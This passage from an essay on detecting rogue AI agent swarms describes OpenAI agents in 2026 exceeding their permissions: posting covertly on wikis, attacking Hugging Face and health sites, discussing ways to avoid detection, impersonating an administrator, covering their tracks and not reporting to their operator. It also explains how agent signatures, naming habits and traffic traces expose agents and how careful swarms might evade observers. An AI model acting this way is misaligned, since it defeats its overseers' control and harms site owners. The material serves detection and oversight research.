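But similar instructions do not prove wrongdoing. Ten thousand shops may use the same template for a customer service assistant, so the operator faces its own version of the base-rate problem. It also has to check what its models are doing. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI had the best view of the agent but discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity.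 It told the Australian government on 10 September.

Privacy protections could reduce what AI providers can see. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Meta is preparing a "Muse Confidential VM" to address concerns about access to customers' data. If this prevents Meta from reading what an agent handles, it will presumably also make it harder for Meta to search for patterns across agents.

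When other people run a model that its developer published or a thief stole, the developer receives none of the copies' instructions or outputs and has no accounts to close. It can still run the model itself and record its habits, but it has no sessions to compare them with. The websites have those sessions, and whoever rents out the computers may know who is paying. Detection would require these parties to combine what they know.

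This weakens the case for detection in the scenario behind much of the concern, where a population copies its own weights to other computers. Only the operator could see the instructions the copies shared, and it can't see them once the copies run elsewhere. If the population instead runs through stolen customer accounts, the operator can still see those instructions and would still have a good chance of finding it.

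### How an agent signs its requests

A website could narrow the search if honest agents identified themselves in a way that impostors couldn't copy. In an interview with Help Net Security, Zohaib Ahmed calls an agent declared if it identifies itself, undeclared if it neither identifies itself nor tries to hide, and disguised if it alters its identity or software traces to resemble an ordinary visitor. Any program can use a declared agent's name, so Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a signature.

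Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, explains the procedure:

1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. It then adds three lines to the request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the location of the directory.
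3. The website, or a security company acting for it, fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the private key.

The programmer Simon Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature covered the website's domain, the page and the type of request, so nobody could move it to a request for a different page. It expired an hour after it was created and included a random value meant for a single use, so a website that keeps track of these values can reject a repeated request.

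A genuine signature will look false if the website checking it reconstructs the signed text incorrectly. SeatGeek, which sells tickets online, lists several ways this can happen, such as including search terms in the page's path. It found these mistakes by running real requests from ChatGPT's agent through Cloudflare's reference software and comparing the results.

Signatures reduce the cover for agents that don't have them. Suppose that m rogue copies and L lawful ones look alike on a website, and that a fraction s of the lawful ones sign their requests. If the rogue copies can't sign, the chance that an unsigned copy is rogue is

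m / (m + (1 − s)L)

With 1,000 rogue and 100,000 lawful copies, the chance that an unsigned copy is rogue is about 1% when no copies sign. It rises to 2% when half the lawful copies sign, 9% when 90% do, and 50% when 99% do. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when nearly all the lawful copies sign. The observer also has to distinguish unsigned copies from people, who don't sign their requests either.

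Few agents currently sign their requests. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* describes a survey by MIT researchers of 30 prominent AI agents in 2025. Twenty-one did not disclose to users or third parties that they were AI, and only seven published stable names and internet addresses that a website could check. According to Jérôme Segura of DataDome, Meta has been signing some requests from Muse and one of its crawlers since about 12 October 2026. He saw no announcement, and signed requests were still a small share at the end of the month.

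OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests so that websites can verify that they come from ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company's help page for website operators. OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, also have their own computers in the cloud, but users can let them work on a local machine, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* explains. Maynard reports that Dots sign their requests when they run in the cloud but don't identify themselves when they run on a customer's computer. OpenAI suggests using the customer's computer when a website blocks the cloud browser.

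An agent on a home computer is hard to distinguish from its owner using network data. Wang and colleagues point out that its traffic comes from a residential connection and that its browser often gives the same generic name as a person's. They conclude that detection can't rely on voluntary identification, because a malicious operator won't take part.

A valid signature also doesn't show who is directing the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control it. If one malicious customer directed a thousand signed copies, every signature would be valid. The website would still know from the signatures which company to ask, and that company has the customer's instructions.

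### The blocks of autumn 2026

A public dispute over whether agents must identify themselves began soon after Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse from its shop. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off Amazon.

Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, although Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests. It also said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. That addresses the complaint about storing login details but not the one about identification.

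Meta had disclosed the second point, though not very prominently. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* compares the consumer announcement with an engineering article from the same day. Only the engineering article mentioned that websites would see Muse's visits as the user's own activity. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta's Muse AI Agent Traffic* goes further, claiming that Muse alters its browser's traces and suppresses signs of automation. If so, Muse would be a disguised agent by Ahmed's definitions, but Fingerprint has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells tools for detecting Muse.

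The banks followed in October. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* sets out what four of them did:

| Bank | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | They may not log in with a customer's details; approved services can still read some data |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money |
| Citigroup | They may not log in or make transactions; approved services have limited access to read data |
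| Wells Fargo | Customers may use them at their own risk under terms effective 24 November |

Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* quotes a JPMorgan spokeswoman's statement to CNBC, which gave safety as the reason for the block. The banks and Amazon also have money at stake. By one estimate, banks could lose $47 billion a year if agents moved household savings to accounts that pay more interest. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, and it says that the one that buys from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

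The bans show that some undeclared agents can be recognised in practice, but not how many go undetected. Schwab's chief executive said that the company blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week, which counts only the attempts it caught. If the real total is close to that, rogue copies would have very few lawful agents to hide among at Schwab. A thousand copies that each tried to move money once in a week would make about 98% of that week's attempts by agents.

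It is harder for the banks to tell whether an agent is doing what its user wanted. Nair, Basil and colleagues, in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, cite an Axios report that some agents had attempted actions apparently independent of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, had not found any rogue ones, according to their source. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* adds that the Axios report doesn't establish that anyone lost money.

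A bank can record that an agent sent $5,000 to a new account, but the request that led to the transfer is in the records of the company running the agent, so neither can easily tell alone whether the agent acted as instructed. From January 2027, under its new customer agreement, JPMorgan will treat everything an agent does in an account as the customer's own instruction, which settles who bears the loss but doesn't help anyone find a rogue agent.

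The blocks could make rogue copies easier to spot if lawful agents start to identify themselves in order to get in, or harder to spot if developers disguise their lawful agents better instead. Fullstory's *Agent Observability in the Age of Undercover AI Shoppers. Game On* predicts that by the end of 2027 all agents dealing with online shops, banks, insurers and payment networks will identify themselves. One reason it gives is that Visa and Mastercard built their payment systems for agents that do so. But if the change in Muse's behaviour that Fullstory noticed in October was deliberate, it was the opposite response to the same pressure.

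### What pooling would cost

A bank, a shop and a model's operator could detect more by combining their records, but nearly all of those records would be about innocent people. Fullstory's product records every click, scroll and tap by both people and agents. A shared archive would also contain people's purchases, bank transactions and conversations with AI systems. Removing names would protect them only partly, since browsing habits alone can quickly identify a returning visitor.

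The test on a group total needs much less data, only two numbers from each website: how many accounts it suspects and the sum of their values on the chosen feature. A hundred sites could run the test without exchanging any customer records. However, each site would first have to identify suspicious accounts on its own, and a positive result wouldn't show which of them to block. A site could also send the model's operator one signed request and ask whether a customer had authorised it. The operator could answer without handing over the conversation, but this would work only for agents that sign their requests.

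Sharing conclusions is risky too, because it spreads mistakes. Suppose ten shops each wrongly block 1% of their customers, independently. A person who uses all ten has about a 10% chance of being blocked by at least one, but almost no chance of being blocked by all of them. If the shops instead rely on one shared list with the same error rate, 1% of people lose access to all ten. Those people would also have trouble proving the mistake, since every shop would have the same record.

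Wrongful blocks already happen to people who use agents. Maynard cites reports from users whose agents could not get through at Yelp, eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines. Some of these companies had chosen to block agents, but in other cases their existing defences had reacted to automated buying as designed. Shared labels can make it hard to tell an undeclared agent from a harmful one. Fingerprint's system labels Muse "bad", which the company says refers to the missing identification and doesn't by itself indicate malicious activity. A shop that acted on the label alone would turn away a customer who had asked an assistant to buy shoes.

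People who use assistive software could get the same treatment even if they don't use an AI agent. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, and someone who navigates by keyboard or voice may hardly move a pointer, much like the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A test on 56 students can't establish how often a detector would mistake such people for agents.

A low average error rate could hide the problem. Suppose a website has a million human sessions, 1% of them by people using assistive software, and its detector wrongly flags 20% of those sessions but only 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 2,000 sessions with assistive software and 990 without, so about two-thirds of the false alarms will fall on users of assistive software, though the overall false alarm rate is only 0.3%.

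## The OpenAI agent swarms of 2026 as a test

In May 2026, AI agents from OpenAI began leaving messages for each other on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. By early July the agents had written about 18,000 posts on DseWiki and other public sites, under more than 3,700 names they had made up. DseWiki keeps old versions of its pages and publishes its server logs, so outsiders can reconstruct what the agents wrote, and who noticed them and when.

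Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen set out the evidence on the website collusion.wiki. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed exercise in looking things up on the web, usually with five questions. An agent might get 15 minutes for the first question and about a minute for each of the others. Many agents received questions that other agents had already answered, so they could save work by finding the answers on the wiki. OpenAI had meant the agents to read web pages but not to write on them.

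The agents may not all have been exact copies. The researchers couldn't tell whether the exercise was part of training, which changes a model's weights, or a test of a finished model. If it was part of training, the agents that posted in May probably had slightly different weights from those that posted in late June.

### Who noticed the agents, and when

Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The data on visits from OpenAI comes from the server logs that collusion.wiki analyses.

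| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first DseWiki posts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki | 0 |
| 2 June | The wiki's moderator notices and deletes posts | 9 |
| 16 June | Activity jumps to about 13,000 edits in a week | 23 |
| 21 June | OpenAI staff apparently first visit the agents' pages | 28 |
| 22 June | The agents stop, apart from a brief return on 1–2 July | 29 |
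| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts | About 95 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | 103 |

The moderator noticed first, without needing statistics, because a sudden run of links from strangers is suspicious on a site that gets two edits a year. But the moderator apparently took the posts for ordinary spam. This was only limited detection, since it identified unwanted activity without revealing that thousands of posts had one source or what that source was. Deleting pages didn't stop the agents. By 19 June they had noticed the deletions and were making backup copies.

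OpenAI appears, from the logs, to have discovered the posting itself. From 21 June, 13 internet addresses registered to the company showed human browsing patterns on the wiki, as did 42 others that the researchers also attribute to its staff. The posting almost stopped the next day. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before publication. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared, and didn't say in its statement when it had found out.

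The outside researchers found the posts more than three months after the first ones appeared, but they began looking only after the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. News of the attack was public by 20 July, so the search took at most about six weeks. The rest of the delay shows how little attention anyone was paying to old wikis. That inattention helps agents that use the wikis, but it is a different advantage from being hard to recognise.

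### From one wiki to more than twenty sites

The researchers started without a suspect site. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what kinds of website agents might be able to write on, and it suggested early wikis, among others. When they asked for specific examples, the family of software that DseWiki belongs to was second on its list of wikis.

An observer may therefore be able to predict where AI agents will go by asking a similar model. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give similar answers, and here the similarity extended to the choice of meeting place. There is no equally easy way to learn what a particular group of human conspirators would think of. However, this is weak evidence because it is only one success, and a programmer who remembered the early web might have produced the same list.

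Finding more sites became much easier after the first. Within a few hours of the report's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was sharing sites it hadn't mentioned. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who coordinate their searches on Discord.

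Other people used similar methods. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups for Reuters on 9 September. Many had matched strings of data on DseWiki to identical strings on other sites or looked for the same usernames. Others had searched for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

This is much easier than pooling weak signs, which can take hundreds of samples. A long string of data that appears on two unrelated websites in the same week can be convincing by itself. The agents made fewer than 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody could have recognised a swarm from those edits alone. The posts on DseWiki served much the same purpose as a captured copy would have, even though the investigators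 had neither the weights nor the instructions.

The counts of affected sites differ. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had credible evidence of agents on 23 sites besides those already reported, the highest published count. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI had counted 18, and a day later Swarmchasers put its total at 14 or more. The lists overlap, so adding the counts would include many sites twice.

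Most of these finds remain unconfirmed. Reuters couldn't verify each claim, though all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten. Axios reported on 10 September that most of the sites had only a handful of posts and that nobody had traced most of them to a company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki. Someone could also have imitated the agents' names once they were public, but this concern doesn't apply to posts with reliable dates in May, June or July.

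### Earlier activity on urlquery.net

A later discovery extended the known period of activity by months. On 23 September, the research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which examined the public records of a security service that scans web addresses. The study found tens of thousands of scans that AI agents had apparently requested, from at least 6 March until at least 16 September. The earliest clear example is an attempt to get statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand.

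Cable and colleagues connected part of this activity to the DseWiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. Many requests were for the same data sources, and one unusual technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April until the day the wiki posts also collapsed. Three times, the agents tried to break into the sites that held the data. The researchers directly link two of these attempts, on an Australian government health site and the statistics site Data USA, to the DseWiki swarm, but not the third, on a University of New Mexico library. They found no sign that any attempt succeeded, but some of the service's scans are private.

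Timing is better evidence of a common operator than of a common model. About 154 days separate mid-April from 16 September, so the chance of an unrelated drop in activity falling on a given day in that period is less than 1%. But a company that stopped several different systems on one day would produce the same pattern. Timing is also weaker evidence when many incidents overlap. Transluce's timeline includes an attack on RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, from 5 May to 18 June. The attack began almost three weeks before the first DseWiki posts and ended four days before they stopped, but a partial overlap can't show that the same agents were responsible.

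The researchers are less confident about some bursts of requests for theme park statistics and Thai government data in November 2025. These resemble the later activity but are less sophisticated. The agents may have changed because they learned the behaviour over several training runs, an explanation the researchers consider consistent with the evidence but unproven. If so, the agents shared a developer and a lineage but didn't all have the same weights. A signature from one month might then be less useful for finding agents from another.

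The March records had been available to the public for more than six months before anyone reported them.

### What Hugging Face and Wikimedia could see

Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed it had caught the attack before any people behind it became involved, Fortune (2026) reports. Hugging Face had not publicly named a source by 20 July, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but OpenAI disclosed later that month that the agents were its own. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its logs, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but investigators needed OpenAI's records to count the agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. MINT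 Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had a harder time working out what had happened on its sites. On 5 October 2026, it announced in *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* that it had found edits by agents it believed to be OpenAI's. Almost all the edits were in areas set aside for practice. Other agents took notes in a public writing tool, and some tried and failed to break into it. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its systems to coordinate.

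Most of the activity was reading. The agents made millions of automated requests for data and hundreds of thousands of queries to one search service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage* reports an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the company's review hadn't yet verified whether its agents caused the outage. Volunteers searching the web for strange phrases could not have found this traffic, because reading a page doesn't leave a public message. Only the Foundation had the logs, and it complained about how much effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity.

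The two wikis are a rough natural test of the argument from cover. On DseWiki, the agents made about 99.9% of the edits since 2016, so there was practically nobody to hide among. On Wikimedia's sites, the agents were much more active, but their activity was mixed with the traffic of some of the world's most popular websites, and the public learned about it about five months after an outage that the agents may have helped cause. This is what we would expect if the dilution argument is right. But the comparison is imperfect, because the agents posted on one site and mostly read on the other, and the Foundation may have noticed the load long before it could attribute it.

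### Four sources of the signature

Shared weights are only one of several reasons the DseWiki agents resembled each other. The table lists these reasons separately, along with what might happen if a similar population ran outside OpenAI.

| Source of likeness | Evidence in the DseWiki case | In a population running elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | The link to OpenAI would disappear; reliance on a few other hosts could replace it |
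| Task | Many agents worked on identical questions | These questions would disappear; a shared aim might leave weaker traces |
| Naming | About half of the agents' names suggested OpenAI | Might survive if the copies still needed names, but would be easy to change |
| Weights | Separate agents made similar choices, including the same wiki | Would survive, but the case doesn't show how strong this likeness is |

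Microsoft Azure rents computing power to many customers, so an Azure address alone doesn't identify anyone. But within minutes of an edit from Azure, the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT usually requested the same page. Together with the names and the visits from OpenAI's offices, this made a strong case that the company was running the agents. An outside customer might have been using OpenAI's models on Azure, but the researchers thought the scale and cost made that unlikely.

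A population that copied its weights to other computers would leave none of this evidence pointing to OpenAI. Its addresses would still be just as concentrated if it rented all its computers from one provider. If it spread over machines with many different owners, an observer would learn little from the addresses, but the other traces could still help. The researchers also attributed to agents the roughly 255 DseWiki edits that did not come from Azure.

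The most convenient search terms came from the agents' shared task. On several text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a single set of Iowa cancer statistics. However, a thousand students cheating on the same exam would also discuss the same odd questions, so this similarity is not evidence that the agents shared weights. It would mostly disappear if the members of a population divided up the work. Members of a population with a political aim would still have that aim in common, but human volunteers for the same cause would too.

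The agents' names came partly from their instructions, although they look more like a habit of the model. Agents typically combined a word related to their task with a date, as in "OAIResearchMar26". OpenAI had apparently told each agent that it was running on a different, random date, so the names differed but still shared a pattern that was easy to recognise. Without those dates in their instructions, the agents might have followed another pattern. Agents that meet in public need some way to recognise and distinguish each other, which may force them to keep a naming habit, but they don't need to name their developer.

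The evidence is least conclusive for the role of the weights. The agents chose the same obscure wiki before they could talk to each other there. Willison suggests that the model might have learned about the wiki in training, which would have led later agents to it. A reader's comment on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers' announcement on the forum LessWrong, offers the simpler explanation that each agent searched for suitable sites by itself and that a language model would try DseWiki early in such a search.

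Under either explanation, agents with similar weights could find each other without exchanging messages, and an observer could find them by following the same reasoning. But the inclination isn't specific to one model. Kimi K3 suggested similar software, and Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents turned a public code repository into a message board. Most of those agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. An observer who finds such a message board can therefore learn that AI agents are at work without learning which model they run on.

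OpenAI could isolate the effect of the weights by giving several models the same task and harness and comparing the names, phrases and sites they choose. It could then move the original model to another harness, since the browsing experiments found that signatures carry over poorly between harnesses. So far, the attribution has relied on everything the agents had in common. Researchers treat the DseWiki agents and those that attacked Hugging Face as two separate swarms without considering whether they had the same weights. They make the distinction because the second group had a different task and wasn't supposed to have internet access.

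### Evidence for both sides

People who think identical copies are easier to detect can point to how quickly one discovery led to others. Volunteers found the next sites within hours and more than ten within five days, without a trained classifier, access to the model or help from OpenAI. The agents had repeated themselves across sites that had nothing else in common, and no agent seems to have recognised the repetition as a danger.

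However, the fairer comparison is with organised people, and that makes the difference in detectability smaller. The 13,000 edits in one week amount to one every 47 seconds, but 3,700 people could have matched that rate by each making one edit every two days. A human group that shared exam answers on DseWiki would have alarmed the moderator just as soon, and investigators could have followed the same questions to other sites. People would probably have chosen less uniform names and posted from many different connections. Each person would also have worked more slowly, and the researchers recognised the agents partly by their superhuman speed.

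Those who think copies can hide can reply that these agents hardly tried to. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* notes that they weren't concealing their affiliation. They discussed ways to avoid detection, and some tried to impersonate the site's administrator, but most openly called themselves agents, even though nobody had authorised their posts. If agents that sign themselves "OpenAIResearcher" can fill a nearly empty website for a month and remain unknown to the public for another two, a population that imitated ordinary users on a busy site might go unnoticed for much longer.

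That argument has to account for how few people were looking. A search that began with no leads succeeded within weeks, and by September several groups were searching. The months before that are good evidence of how much attention people paid to such agents in early 2026, but weaker evidence of how long a similar swarm would last now. The case also doesn't test whether copies can vary their behaviour enough to pass as unrelated, because the DseWiki agents were trying to get other agents to recognise them.

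The Hugging Face agents tried to cover their tracks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Of the roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI to the unauthorised coordination, and none did. If each agent had decided independently, the chance of any one reporting was unlikely to be above 0.25%, since at that rate there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. But copies of one model may all decide alike, and these agents could also read each other's messages, so the chance could have been much higher even though none reported.

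Unnamed OpenAI employees confirmed to Reuters that they had known about the wiki agents for weeks. A rogue AI population with no human operator would have no employees who could talk to reporters.

### Counting only the swarms that somebody found

This evidence includes only swarms that somebody found. Suppose that 100 swarms had been active, 50 careless and 50 careful, and that observers found 80% of the careless ones but only 4% of the careful ones. They would know of 40 careless swarms and two careful ones. About 95% of the known swarms would have been easy to trace, even though 48 of the 50 careful swarms had escaped detection. The ease of tracing the DseWiki agents is therefore very weak evidence about swarms that remain undiscovered.

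The volunteers searched for the names, phrases and questions of the DseWiki agents, so they could find only similar agents. This is partly why the more than twenty sites look like the work of one uniform population. The early research on Twitter spambots had the same problem. Investigators also depended on sites that kept public records. DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and some deleted pages on the affected sites can no longer be recovered.

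Detected cases can also go uncounted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents' internal messages in early July, after the agents had been exchanging them for months. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when. According to Redwood Research, the outside review of the Hugging Face attack concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training. Counting only published cases would therefore underestimate both how often operators notice their own agents and how many agents nobody notices.

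Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and investigators could apply it to websites. If one group finds a sites, another finds b, and c sites are on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / c

With lists of 18 and 23 sites, hypothetical overlaps of 15 and 10 would suggest totals of about 28 and 41, respectively. The formula assumes that the groups search independently, but most of the investigators started from the same DseWiki data. They would tend to find the same obvious sites, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also can't include sites with no public traces, since neither group could find them.

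A planted test would give better information. With site owners' permission, researchers could have agents leave harmless messages on 20 websites and ask volunteers to find them without a list. If the volunteers found 12, their success rate would be 60%, and 23 real finds would suggest a total of about 38 sites of the same kind. The researchers could then repeat the test with agents that don't use recognisable names, and with human teams, to measure how much harder a careful population is to find and whether organised people are any better at avoiding detection.
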